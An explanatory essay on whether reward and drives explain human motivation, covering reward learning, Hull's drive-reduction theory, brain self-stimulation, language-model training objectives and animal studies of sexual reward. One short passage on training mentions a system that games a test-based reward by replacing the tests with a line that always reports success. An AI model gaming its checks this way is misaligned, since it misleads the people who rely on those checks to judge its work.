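# Whether reward and drives explain human thought, and whether machine training could produce minds like ours

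## Reward, drives and training objectives

Reward theories of motivation hold that people and animals are born finding a small number of things good or bad (food, warmth, sex, pain and, on some accounts, the approval of others) and learn to want everything else through its links to these. The same idea underlies reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science in which a machine learns by trial and error, and actions followed by reward become more likely. Developers now train AI systems partly in this way, which raises the question of whether a machine trained by reward would come to want things and think as people do.

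A newborn feels hunger, and milk relieves it. The child learns that food comes from the kitchen, then that money buys food, and later that a job brings money. At forty, she is a structural engineer who stays late to redo a calculation that nobody will check. Does hunger explain why she stays late?

Reward and drives plainly explain short chains of goals. In the introduction to Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the standard textbook on learning from reward, Phil makes breakfast. He walks to the cupboard to get cereal and fetches a spoon to eat it with. Without the cereal, he would have no reason to fetch the spoon. If careers depended on hunger in the same way, people would stop working once they had a full stomach and a secure pension, but often they don't.

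The psychologist Gordon Allport built a theory on such cases. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he described a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living, became a wealthy banker, and craved the sea more than ever. Allport granted that every adult purpose goes back to some need in infancy, but thought the remaining link was "historical, not functional". His everyday cases illustrate the theory more than they test it. A defender of reward can reply that the sea now rewards the banker in some other way, such as through excitement or the regard of old shipmates. Defenders can give this reply in almost any case, which is a reason to define the terms before going further.

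### Reward functions, drives and goals

A reward function is the rule, innate in an animal or written by a programmer, that scores what happens and so drives learning. A primary reward is an event that is rewarding without prior learning, such as eating when hungry. A secondary reward, such as money, becomes rewarding through learned links to other rewards.

A drive is an internal state, such as hunger, that makes certain outcomes rewarding and pushes behaviour towards them. The can-collecting robot in Sutton and Barto's third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, has no drives. It earns 1 point for each empty can it collects and loses 3 points if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. As the charge falls, going home to recharge can become the better choice, but recharging itself always scores zero. Hunger, by contrast, changes how rewarding food is.

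A value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. A chess position can have a high value although no reward arrives until the game is over. The *Introduction* treats rewards as primary and these estimates as secondary, since without rewards there would be nothing to estimate, yet it is the estimates that guide choice. A goal is a represented outcome that an agent selects its actions to bring about. Values, in the everyday plural, are the lasting things a person or system cares about, as opposed to the reward signals that may have shaped them. (Sutton and Barto also write "values" for the outputs of a value function, which is a different use of the word.)

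A person's goals can conflict with their reward function. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *Reward Function Design*. Many people refuse a highly addictive drug because they foresee the addiction. Their reward function would score the drug as good, but their value function scores the plan of taking it as bad, and they act on the value function's score. An alcoholic who takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, even changes how alcohol will feel in order to protect a goal. Reward may well have formed that goal, for example through health or the trust of a family. Even so, an observer could not have worked out the person's goal from a complete list of what their brain scores as good.

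### What reward might explain

"Reward explains human thought" can mean four different things, and the engineer at her desk helps to separate them.

The claim that reward explains human thought can be read as a claim about where goals come from. On this reading, a person cares about sound structures because caring about them once led, directly or indirectly, to food, comfort or praise. Evidence for this would come from her past and from experiments on how new wants form.

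It can also be a claim about what energises behaviour, for example, that received or expected reward is keeping her in the office tonight. The two claims are easy to confuse, but a person can hold one without the other. Allport accepted that early needs start the process but denied that they still power it.

Reward could also influence what people think about. The textbook theory in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* allows for actions that control what an agent thinks about or where it directs its attention. A rewarded line of thought would then tend to recur, as other rewarded actions do. Byrnes adds that thoughts can also trigger reward. For example, a person who realises, an hour after a confusing remark, that it was a compliment gets the reward at that moment, though nothing new has happened outside their head. If Byrnes is right, reward could explain a good deal of daydreaming, worry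 and rehearsed argument.

The most ambitious claim is that reward and drives explain how people can think at all, such as how the engineer can picture a bridge, notice that a load is unsupported, and work out what an extra beam would change. The textbook theory explains much less about this. It starts from a "state", meaning whatever information the learner has about its surroundings, and the *Introduction* almost entirely leaves out how that state is constructed so that it can concentrate on decisions. Some learners also have a model, a component that predicts what will follow an action, but a learner can correct a wrong prediction whether or not the outcome was rewarding. Hunger may get a student to open the engineering manual, but it doesn't explain how she understands what she reads.

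Origins, energy and attention are all relevant to what people want, but evidence about their wants is not necessarily evidence about what they can do.

### Turing's child machine

The proposal to train a machine by pleasure and pain is nearly as old as the computer, and doubts about how much such training could teach arose soon after. Barto's retrospective article *Reinforcement Learning* (2019) quotes a design from a 1948 report by the mathematician Alan Turing. When the machine reaches a configuration for which it has no settled action, it picks an action at random and records the choice tentatively. A pain stimulus cancels all the tentative entries, and a pleasure stimulus makes them permanent. Barto traces the principle of trial and error to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's 1911 "law of effect", which holds that a response becomes more firmly connected with its situation when satisfaction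 follows and less so when discomfort follows.

Two years later, in the paper that introduced his imitation game, Turing (1950) suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult's. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". A reward signal would make the events leading up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal would make the events leading up to it less likely to recur. He noted that these definitions don't assume the machine has feelings. He had built one such child machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

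He also thought that rewards and punishments "can at best be a part of the teaching process". His reason was arithmetical. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information reaching the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. His example was a child learning to recite "Casabianca", a Victorian schoolroom poem, by guessing at it and taking a blow for every wrong guess. The cost is easy to estimate. Picking one letter out of 26 takes up to five yes-or-no answers, so the 27 letters of the opening line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", could take 135, and the poem goes on for many more lines. (A graded score would carry somewhat more than a yes or a no, though still far less than the text.)

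Turing therefore wanted "unemotional" channels of communication as well. Reward and punishment could teach the machine to obey orders in some language, and the orders could then be sent through these channels. On Turing's account, reward may get a pupil to listen, but the pupil learns most of the content from the orders.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the "expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal" (reward). "Scalar" means that the signal is a single number, "cumulative" that the long-run total counts rather than just the next reward, and "expected" that the total is averaged over chance.

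Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among possible histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and they allow gambles between histories. Their theorem gives five conditions:

- The agent can compare any two prospects, even if only to be indifferent between them.
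- Its preferences do not run in circles.
- If it prefers A to B, it still prefers A when both come mixed with the same chance of C.
- If B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Placing the same event in front of two histories scales the difference between them by a fixed factor for that event, which sets how the agent discounts the future.

A reward that depends only on the agent's latest experience, together with a rule for discounting, can reproduce the preferences if and only if all five hold.

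Living things may break some of these conditions. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue that bodily needs behave more like limits to respect than quantities to maximise. Suppose an animal wants as much food as it can get while keeping its average risk of death at or below 5 per cent. Open ground offers 10 units of food at 10 per cent risk, and the hedge offers 4 units at 4 per cent. The open ground breaks the limit, so the animal prefers the hedge. Now suppose that, whichever option it chooses, the animal has a 50 per cent chance of staying in its burrow instead, with no food and no risk. The open ground then offers an average of 5 units at 5 per cent risk, and the hedge 2 units at 2 per cent, so the animal prefers the open ground. This reversal violates the third condition, so no single reward number can represent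 the animal's goal. Experiments would be needed to show whether real animals have preferences of exactly this form.

The hypothesis has a more basic limit for a theory of human motives, because it concerns how goals can be described rather than what causes them. If the engineer's preferences satisfy the five conditions, somebody could write a reward function that fits her devotion to bridges, whatever caused it. The theorem does not show that a reward signal in her brain produced that devotion.

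It also leaves open where the reward function comes from. Hamidi and Deacon write that in animals it ultimately comes from evolution, working through the levels of temperature, salt or energy that a body must maintain. In AI research, an engineer supplies it.

### How developers train machines

A machine learning procedure adjusts a system to improve some quantity, called the training objective. The term is broader than "reward function" because some objectives involve no reward. Developers train language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, mainly with three objectives.

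In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text, most of it written by people. It receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the actual continuation more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that continuation, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter, and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. Barto distinguishes this sort of error correction from learning by reward. An error measures the gap between an output and a known right answer, whereas a reward only evaluates the output and can be given without knowing the right answer. In text prediction the passage contains the right answer, so the method is closer to Turing's unemotional channel than to his pleasure and pain.

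At a later stage of training, people compare two answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict which one they would prefer. Its score serves as the reward. In a common variant, a model judges the answers instead, following principles written by the developers. Either way, the score tracks the judge's approval, which an answer can earn by being correct or only seeming so.

Automatic checks don't need a judge, because a mathematics problem has a known solution and a computer program either passes its tests or fails them. These checks are easy to run, and an answer is unlikely to pass just by being pleasing, but they too can miss what the designer wanted. Byrnes mentions a reward for passing tests that a system can collect by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* has an older warning that a chess program rewarded for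 taking pieces may find a way to take them but lose the game.

None of the three objectives, as developers normally use them, includes anything like hunger. For example, a correct proof gets the same score whether the model has already succeeded a thousand times or never.

### Three kinds of human-like thinking

Whether such training could produce minds like ours depends on what "like ours" means. A system might have similar goals, such as company, fairness or a good reputation. Its motives might be organised similarly, with several drives that vary in strength and compete for control, whatever goals they produce. Or it might reason similarly, making the same inferences and mistakes as people.

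Even people can be alike in one of these ways and differ in another. A detective and a forger may reason alike but want opposite things. A monk and a commodities trader have the same hunger and the same need for company, but live for different ends. A daughter and a hired nurse can both work to keep an old man comfortable, but from quite different motives.

Human text contains many worked steps of human reasoning, so a system trained to predict that text is under pressure to reproduce those steps. It is under no comparable pressure to develop drives such as hunger. Training on approval scores favours behaviour that people endorse, but a system might produce that behaviour because it has goals like theirs or because it has some other goal that leads to the same answers.

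## Whether wants come from reducing bodily needs

A monk and a commodities trader feel the same hunger but live very different lives. A theory that traces all wants to hunger and similar needs has to explain that difference by what each has learned. Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale University, built the most exact theory of this kind, and it dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. Hull wrote it as numbered postulates, which made it easier to test.

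### Hull's drive-reduction theory

Hull began with needs, such as a lack of food, which produce drives. According to *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, his revision of November 1949, the hunger drive climbs steadily for the first three hours without food, peaks at about 59 hours, and fades by about 100 as the animal weakens. Animals are also born with some reactions that are more likely to end the need than responses picked at random.

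Hull's next premise is that if an animal responds to a stimulus and the bodily signals of a need then drop, the stimulus becomes more likely to bring out the same response again. Psychologists call this reinforcement, and in Hull's theory the reward is the drop in the signals. For example, after a hungry rat presses a lever, eats and feels less hungry, the sight of the lever is more likely to make it press again.

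Hull multiplied drive by the strength of the habit and by three other factors, including the size of the reward and how soon it comes. If the habit has a strength of 0.8 and the other factors equal 1, a drive of 10 gives a tendency to act of 8, and a drive of zero gives no tendency at all, however well the animal has learned. (Hull did allow one drive to partly energise habits learned under another, so a thirsty rat might press a lever that used to bring food.)

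The remaining premise derives all other motives from bodily ones. Something neutral that regularly accompanies a drive and its sudden relief can itself come to arouse a drive, and secondary rewards form in a similar way. *Nature of love* (Harlow, 1958) described this as the common view among psychologists and sociologists. They thought the primary drives were mainly hunger, thirst, elimination, pain and sex, and that a baby comes to love its mother because she relieves them. Harlow disagreed, and tested the claim on infant monkeys with mothers made of cloth. A follower of Hull could similarly trace the structural engineer's careful work to her parents' approval.

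The theory therefore implies that an animal will not learn to work for an event that neither reduces a drive nor has any learned link to an event that does.

### Rats that worked for electric current

The psychologist James Olds found such an event partly by chance. He had put a wire into a rat's brain, and he sent a brief current through it whenever the rat entered one corner of its enclosure. The rat kept coming back to that corner. Olds and Milner (1954) reported the effect in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, and Olds (1958) reviewed the experiments that followed in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*.

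In the standard design, a rat stood in a small box with a pedal, and each press sent a current into its brain for up to half a second. It got no food or water for pressing. When the pedal did nothing, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening, and at most five times an hour after that. With the current on, they pressed at least 200 times in the first hour if the site was rewarding. At the best sites, rates reached 7,000 an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate.

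Colleagues suspected that the current made the rats frantic in a box where almost any movement hit the pedal, or that each shock left something like an itch that the next one relieved. Olds answered both objections with a maze in which rats had to run to the far end to find the pedal. He timed their first run each day, a full day after their last shock. The average fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to about 50, 30 and then 12 on the following days. The rats had learned where to go, and an itch from the last shock could not have lasted overnight.

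Well-fed rats also crossed a grid that shocked their feet to reach the current, and they put up with far stronger shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would bear for a meal. A later article by Olds, *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, describes rats that could eat for only 45 minutes a day. When he offered them brain stimulation during that time, they gave up food almost completely and would have starved if he had not stepped in.

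Hull's defenders could reasonably reply that relief from hunger may normally trigger a signal in the brain that causes learning, and that the electrode may produce this signal directly. The rats' behaviour would then show that the signal is enough for learning, but not what normally triggers it. Some of Olds's results connect the reward sites with bodily needs. At one site and one level of current, a rat responded 200 per cent more when hungry than when full. At another site, a castrated rat stopped pressing as its male hormones declined and started again after an injection of testosterone.

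Olds's results on feeding are harder to reconcile with Hull's theory. Electric current in one part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, makes rats eat voraciously. On Hull's theory, this current should raise a drive and feel like a punishment, but rats worked harder for it than for almost any other stimulation. Current in a neighbouring area makes them stop eating, which should be a relief, but they avoided it. Olds admitted in 1958 that one electrode might reach separate but adjacent drive and reward cells. Even so, he came to think eating tends to sustain itself once it starts, which would help an animal store fat before a lean season.

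### Puzzles without food and sweetness without calories

Rewards from ordinary life make a fairer test than electrodes, which no animal meets in the wild. In 1950 Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer reported giving eight rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle that could be opened by pulling out a pin, undoing a hook and lifting a hinged cover. The monkeys got no food for opening it, but they worked at it anyway, and after about two weeks they usually opened it within a minute. When the experimenters then put food inside, the monkeys made more mistakes.

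Real food did not help the monkeys, so they probably weren't working because opening things had brought them food in the past, as a follower of Hull might argue. Harlow instead proposed a "manipulation drive", which keeps Hull's vocabulary but loses much of what made the theory testable. An experimenter can measure a rat's hunger in hours since its last meal before seeing what the rat does. But the only evidence of a monkey's manipulation drive is that it manipulates things, and the same reasoning would let anyone invent a drive for any activity, such as stamp collecting. Even a real manipulation drive would not explain how the monkey worked out that it had to remove the pin before undoing the hook.

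Saccharin tastes sweet but supplies almost no nourishment. Fred Sheffield and his colleagues showed in the 1950s that rats will work for it, and *Responsiveness and Reliability of a Sipping Device to Measure Motivation* describes a later study in which hungry and well-fed rats pressed for it at similar rates. Hull's multiplication of drive by habit strength predicts that the hungry rats would press more. Sheffield's hungry rats also went on responding, whereas secondary rewards usually fade when no primary reward follows them. This counts against the objection that sweetness is a secondary reward learned from mother's milk. The attraction of sweetness can also be strong. *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (Lenoir, Serre and colleagues, 2007) reports that 94 per cent of rats preferred saccharin water to intravenous cocaine. Male rats will also work for copulation that ends before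 ejaculation, which raises arousal without discharging it.

The opposite test supplies nourishment without taste. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, a 2018 review, describes rats that could press a bar to send food straight into their stomachs. In some studies they didn't press at all, and in others they earned only about 30 per cent of their normal calories. Rats did learn to press when each infusion came with a mouthful of saccharin. Hungry rats walked slowly towards a place where milk would enter the stomach directly, but ran to a place where they could drink it.

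However, animals do learn from nutrients in the gut. Sclafani (2016), in *Ingestive Classics*, recounts a 1968 experiment in which Garvin Holman let hungry rats drink a calorie-free flavoured solution and then put liquid food into their stomachs. The rats came to prefer that flavour. Relieving a need therefore seems able to make a taste rewarding, even where it does little to make a rat press a bar.

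### Reward as movement towards a setpoint

In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), Keramati and Gutkin rebuilt Hull's theory with the mathematics of reinforcement learning. The body has a preferred level, or setpoint, for each variable it regulates, such as temperature or blood sugar. Drive is the distance between the body's present state and its setpoints, and reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces that distance.

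In a simplified version with one variable, energy, suppose the setpoint is 10, a portion of food adds 2, and drive is the squared distance between the energy level and the setpoint.

| Energy before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same portion is five times as rewarding to the hungrier animal, and it punishes a full one. Reward also depends on the size of the meal. An animal at 4 gets the maximum reward of 36 from a meal of 6, but it gets no reward from a meal of 12, which overshoots to 16. Keramati and Gutkin propose this rise and fall as a test, since in some rival models reward grows in proportion to meal size.

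In the full formula, one need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. The formula raises each distance to a power, adds the results and takes a root of the total. With fourth powers and a square root, the hungry animal's portion still gives a reward of 20 if the animal lacks only food. If the animal is also 6 units short of water, the same portion gives only about 11.5. This fits evidence that hunger dampens sexual behaviour.

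Keramati and Gutkin proved that when later rewards count for less, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its setpoints. An animal therefore can't come out ahead by starving itself and then eating. Falling from 8 to 4 loses 32 points and climbing back earns 32, so the animal would break even if delay didn't matter. But if each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, the meal counts for only 28.8 points, and the animal loses 3.2 overall.

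The new version answers several objections to Hull. One is that animals often act before they need anything, for example by eating ahead of a shortage. In one experiment, rats received the same cue each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. Their bodies had learned to warm up in advance, and the model learns the same response because it reduces the total future deviation from normal temperature. The new version also makes it easier to explain why people want money. Hull asserted that neutral things can become rewarding but didn't explain how. With a learned value function, a coin can become rewarding because it predicts later relief.

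Keramati and Gutkin account for stomach feeding by supposing that the brain estimates from a food's taste and smell how much good it will do, and computes the reward from that estimate. Food that bypasses the mouth gets an estimate of zero. In an experiment they simulated, thirsty animals learned to peck at a key for water only if the water reached their mouths. But how much they took before stopping depended on the total amount delivered, whether or not it passed through the mouth. Holman's result also fits, if what happens in the gut slowly corrects the brain's estimate for a flavour.

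Saccharin is harder for drive reduction to explain. Keramati and Gutkin attribute its appeal to a mistaken estimate of nourishment, but an animal that learned this estimate should correct it after enough calorie-free drinks. The mistake could persist if evolution fixed the estimate in advance. For very tasty foods, they also try adding a bonus to the reward that doesn't depend on need. In the example above, a bonus of 8 raises the full animal's reward from −4 to +4, and the animal keeps eating as though its setpoint were 12. This reproduces overeating, but it means that part of the reward isn't drive reduction.

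The model does not explain why Harlow's monkeys opened hasps, because opening a hasp does not return any bodily variable to normal. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that rewards not tied to a regulated variable, such as novelty and company, remain a key challenge.

### Where the setpoints come from

Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, try to extend the theory to such cases. They start from what they call the reward paradox. A video game awards points, but nature provides only sensations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and the animal's own brain has to work out what they are worth. If the brain measures its distance from a desired state, it can calculate reward from that measurement, without an outside source.

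They then suggest that people learn new setpoints, for financial stability, professional status or moral worth, and act to close whichever gap is largest. This would cover people who climb mountains or finish crosswords for no visible reward, and the engineer, who wants a bridge she knows is safe. But the extension has the same weakness as the manipulation drive. Researchers can find the setpoint for body temperature by measuring the temperature the body defends. If any goal can count as a setpoint, saying that someone is reducing her distance from it may only restate that she has the goal. The proposal would need independent evidence, for example that people who are equally far behind on two goals switch between them as the distance formula predicts.

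Hamidi and Deacon object that evolution doesn't ultimately explain even bodily setpoints, because it presupposes organisms that already maintain and copy themselves. They look for the ultimate explanation in the physics of how such organisms first held themselves together.

Explaining natural selection itself matters less for a theory of motives than for a theory of life, because natural selection explains well enough why a mammal defends its temperature or its salt level. Learned setpoints are harder to explain, because evolution can't have supplied them ready-made. The engineer didn't inherit her preferred level of bridge safety, so something during her lifetime must have set it.

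## How sexual reward works and finds its object

Most people come to want a lover at roughly the same age, without being taught to, although nobody is born with this want. By contrast, few people ever come to want a safe bridge, which is also an acquired want. Sexual desire is therefore a good test of how an innate reward can lead to a want for something a newborn cannot yet recognise.

Sexual reward is also hard to explain with theories built on bodily needs. A person who stops eating dies within months, but someone who never has sex can live to ninety. Ventura-Aquino and Ågmo (2023) quote an old proverb, "Without copulation, no population", which implies that the species needs sex but an individual animal doesn't. Sex doesn't bring the body's salt, sugar or temperature back to normal, so it has no obvious setpoint.

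The drive can be strong all the same. As they report in *Male rats prefer sex to food after 6 days of food deprivation*, Sachs and Marsan kept food from thirty male rats for up to six days, then offered each one food and a receptive female together. Within half an hour 25 of the males had ejaculated twice, and 21 of those 25 left the food alone until they had ejaculated. (Going without food did make them slower to start.)

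Even the pause after sex does not seem to be needed to refill a store. In an experiment described by Stanford Medicine (2023), male mice normally needed five days to recover after ejaculating. When researchers stimulated one group of neurons in the hypothalamus, males that had just ejaculated started mating again within about a second. The same stimulation made males mate with inanimate objects.

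The timing of sexual desire also makes it hard to explain as learned from reward. A baby drinks milk within hours of birth, so its value function can learn from real meals. But sexual desire strengthens at puberty, after a decade or more of other learning, and a thirteen-year-old with a crush has usually never had sex. How the brain picks out a classmate as something to want is a separate problem from what makes sex rewarding, and experimenters have made more progress on what makes sex rewarding.

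### Which part of sex is rewarding

Hull's theory predicts that copulation without ejaculation will be a poor reward. Sheffield, Wulff and Backer tested this in 1951. They let male rats that had never ejaculated run down an alley to a receptive female, and separated each pair before the male could ejaculate. The males still ran faster as the trials went on. In 1955 Jerome Kagan compared mounting without penetration, penetration without ejaculation, and complete copulation as rewards in a maze. Complete copulation produced the best learning and mounting alone the worst.

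Later experimenters mostly used the conditioned place preference test, which measures whether an animal chooses to spend time where something good has happened to it. Quintana, Mac Cionnaith and Pfaus (2022), in *Behavioral, Neural, and Molecular Mechanisms of Conditioned Mate Preference*, describe Anders Ågmo and Raúl Berenfeld's version. The test box had compartments that differed in floor, colour and lighting, and male rats usually preferred the dark one. Each male copulated to ejaculation in a separate chamber, and the experimenters then moved him straight to the compartment he liked less and left him there for half an hour. After several rounds, the males spent more time in that compartment when they could roam freely. Since they had never copulated there, they must have linked the place with the state that follows ejaculation.

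The place test also gives Kagan's ranking. According to *Modeling Human Sexual Motivation in Rodents* (Le Moëne and Ågmo, 2019), several penetrations without ejaculation can produce a place preference, though ejaculation works better and mounting alone does not work. *The role of orgasm in the development and shaping of partner preferences* (Coria-Avila, Herrera-Covarrubias and colleagues, 2016) adds that incomplete copulation is a reward mainly for males that have never ejaculated, such as Sheffield's rats.

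Arousal before ejaculation also seems to matter. In one experiment that Coria-Avila and colleagues review, a divider with holes that only the female could fit through separated each male from a scented female. With one hole, males waited longer for the female to return and later preferred females with that scent. With four holes, they waited less and formed no significant preference, although they ejaculated on every training trial. A follower of Hull could say that a longer wait builds more tension, so that ejaculation brings a larger drop, but Sheffield's males learned when tension rose without dropping.

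Female rats find copulation rewarding chiefly when they control its pace. *Being friendly*, a review of this work, describes females that mated for an hour. Only those that could leave and come back formed a place preference. In another test, females preferred a compartment linked with paced mating to one linked with a small dose of morphine.

### Opioids, dopamine and two kinds of wanting

Ågmo and Berenfeld also tried to find out which brain chemicals the reward depends on. Five minutes before copulation, they gave some males naloxone, which blocks the receptors for the brain's own opioids. These males copulated but formed no place preference. Males given pimozide, which blocks dopamine receptors, did form one. An injection of morphine without sex had the same effect as ejaculation. Ågmo and Berenfeld concluded that the reward depends on opioids and not on dopamine.

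Evidence has since challenged both parts of that conclusion. Mehrara and Baum (1990), in *Naloxone disrupts the expression but not the acquisition by male rats*, reported that males on naloxone learned the preference normally. Naloxone weakened the preference only if they got it later, when choosing where to go. Two differences between the experiments might explain the conflicting results. Mehrara and Baum used 1 or 5 milligrams per kilogram, while *Being friendly* gives a dose of 16 for the earlier work. Their males also mated inside the compartment, so they could link it with the whole encounter, including the sight and smell of the female, and not only with the aftermath.

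Pimozide acts mostly on one family of dopamine receptors. In *D1-like antagonist blocks conditioned place preference induced by ejaculation in male rats*, Domínguez-Salazar, Naser and Velázquez-Moctezuma (2014) used a drug that blocks the other family, D1-like receptors, and the males no longer preferred the place they associated with ejaculation. Male rats also normally become keener on females after their first copulation. *Haloperidol challenge during copulation prevents subsequent increase in male sexual motivation* (2000) measured this by how fast 34 males ran down a runway. Males that had copulated under haloperidol, another dopamine blocker, did not show the usual increase. So opioids probably produce much of the pleasure, but dopamine contributes to what the animal learns from it.

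There is less evidence from humans, but it also suggests that opioids are involved in sexual reward. Naloxone dulls the pleasure of orgasm in men, as Pfaus, Scardochio and colleagues (2016) note in *Do rats have orgasms?*, and it lowers the pleasure people take in erotic pictures, according to *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*.

Wanting a partner and being able to copulate also depend on different parts of the brain. The textbook chapter *Motivated Behavior* describes male rats that learned to press a lever for access to a female. After damage to the medial preoptic area, part of the brain region that controls mating, they could no longer mount her but kept pressing the lever. After damage to the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, they stopped pressing.

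A poisoning experiment separates sexual approach from copulation in intact animals. Ågmo repeatedly let males ejaculate with a female that smelled of fish oil and then made the males ill. Afterwards they avoided females with that smell. They still approached unscented females as eagerly as before but would not copulate with them either, so a single measure of "sex drive" could not describe their behavior.

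### Learning whom to want

Experiments with rats show that learning can shape an animal's taste in partners. Tod Kippin, James Pfaus and their colleagues painted almond scent on receptive females and let males copulate with them. The same males also met unscented females that were not receptive. When each male could later choose between two receptive females, one scented and one not, he tended to ejaculate with the scented one. Males trained with scented unreceptive females and unscented receptive ones preferred the unscented female. A third group, for which scent had been unrelated to receptivity, showed no preference.

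Kippin and Pfaus then traced the effect to the minutes after ejaculation. When they replaced an unscented female with a scented one during that recovery period, the male still came to prefer the scent. Males even learned to prefer cadaverine, a chemical that smells of rotting flesh and that rats normally avoid.

Clothing can become a sexual cue for rats, as smell can. Male rats came to prefer females wearing a small harness-like jacket after copulating with females that wore one. In another experiment, the males themselves wore the jacket for their first ten sexual experiences. When tested without it, significantly fewer copulated to ejaculation, and those that did took longer. Males that had gained their first experience without a jacket copulated normally when they had to wear one, so discomfort or novelty doesn't explain the result.

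Michael Domjan and his colleagues gave male Japanese quail half a minute with a stuffed female, with which they could copulate, and then access to a live one. For one group, the experimenters covered a little more of the stuffed bird with terrycloth on each trial until none of it was visible. A second group saw the fully covered object from the start. When the experimenters later presented the covered object without a live female afterward, males from the first group stayed closer to it and tried to copulate with it more often than males from the second.

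Both groups had learned that a live hen followed the cloth, so this association cannot explain the difference between them. The gradual group had started with an object that already looked like a quail. Its feathers and shape probably triggered innate responses, which learning then transferred to the cloth. In a later experiment, males kept copulating with a terrycloth object after it had stopped predicting a female, but a light used as the signal had no such lasting effect. Being able to mount the cloth object may help maintain the habit.

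Some of this learning does not require sex. Keith Kendrick and his colleagues had sheep raise newborn goats, and goats raise newborn sheep, while also letting the young animals meet their own species. As adults, both sexes chose to socialise and mate with the species that had raised them, and the effect was stronger and lasted longer in males. A sheep's choice of mate therefore seems to depend on growing up among sheep, as almost all lambs do, and evidently not on a fixed picture of a sheep in its genes. In a rat study, experimenters stroked male pups in bedding that smelled of lemon. In their first sexual encounters as adults, those males tended to ejaculate with a lemon-scented female.

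### From rats to people

Le Moëne and Ågmo urge "extreme caution" in applying rat results to people. A sexual encounter between people is usually continuous, whereas a female rat takes up the mating posture about 200 times over some seven hours, for a second or two each time. Both rats spend most of the time between contacts doing other things. Rats need smell, combined with sight or sound, to become interested in a partner. People respond to sight and sound, and Le Moëne and Ågmo find no evidence that human attraction depends on smell. They also doubt that rats, unlike people, have sexual fantasies, and they argue that social convention largely determines human sexual behavior.

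Much of the human data comes from questionnaires, which Le Moëne and Ågmo distrust. Heterosexual men, for example, report far more partners than heterosexual women do, although every new partner for a man is also a new partner for a woman. Laboratory studies avoid self-reports by measuring blood flow to the genitals, but a man's erection in a laboratory may be a poor predictor of whom he would approach at a party. Even in rats, how eagerly a male approached a female hardly predicted how quickly he would mount her.

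Some of this learning seems to carry over to people. In one experiment that Le Moëne and Agmo admire, women saw a neutral picture paired with clitoral stimulation. After a few pairings, the picture alone increased blood flow to the vagina. Georgiadis and colleagues (2012) are more optimistic about comparing rats with people, and argue that the two look much more alike when researchers compare wanting, liking and inhibition instead of particular movements. The safest inference from the animal work is that mammals can attach sexual reward to new cues, but this work doesn't show how any particular person acquired their tastes.

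### The symbol grounding problem

In all these experiments, the animal could see or smell the cue. Human desire often concerns things that no sense organ detects directly, such as a married colleague or a stranger who writes good letters. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how fixed innate circuits can pick out a concept that the brain has to learn. Byrnes gives attraction to healthy food and aggression towards rivals as further examples.

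In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that genes cannot solve the problem directly. Turner compares them to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The trained AI may well have a concept of a tree somewhere in its network, but before training, the engineer doesn't know which parts of the network will hold that concept or in what form. So nobody can write a program in advance that finds the concept and counts the trees.

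Genes are in a similar position. They can wire a circuit to the cells that carry signals out of the eye, because those cells develop in a predictable place. Turner allows that such a circuit might detect cute faces and trigger reward. Concepts such as death or cheating on a partner form later, and where and how the brain encodes them depends on what the person has learned.

A circuit could find important concepts if they formed in much the same place in everyone, for example at a fixed distance from the areas that detect edges and shapes. Turner argues against this that people blind from birth develop a very different layout. A circuit wired to the usual location for the concept of a person would miss it in them, yet they still care about others. This is a good argument against fixed locations, but there may be other ways to find a concept. Turner at first put the chance that evolution had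 found a way to do this for thoughts about other people below 4 per cent. The estimate for several such concepts then rose to about 8 per cent after a conversation with a colleague, and later fell to 3 per cent.

Turner's argument leaves room for innate attraction that starts from the senses. One reply to the essay calls the mechanism "proxy matching". A newly hatched chick has a crude innate detector for large things that move nearby, which in normal life means its mother. While the detector is active, the rest of the brain learns in detail what she looks like, and the learned picture then takes over. If the chick sees a human first, it follows the human. Sexual attraction could work similarly, with rough detectors for faces, body shape and smooth skin giving learned concepts their first sexual charge. Other circuits could dampen attraction to people who were familiar in early childhood,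 who are usually relatives. (Psychologists call this dampening the Westermarck effect.)

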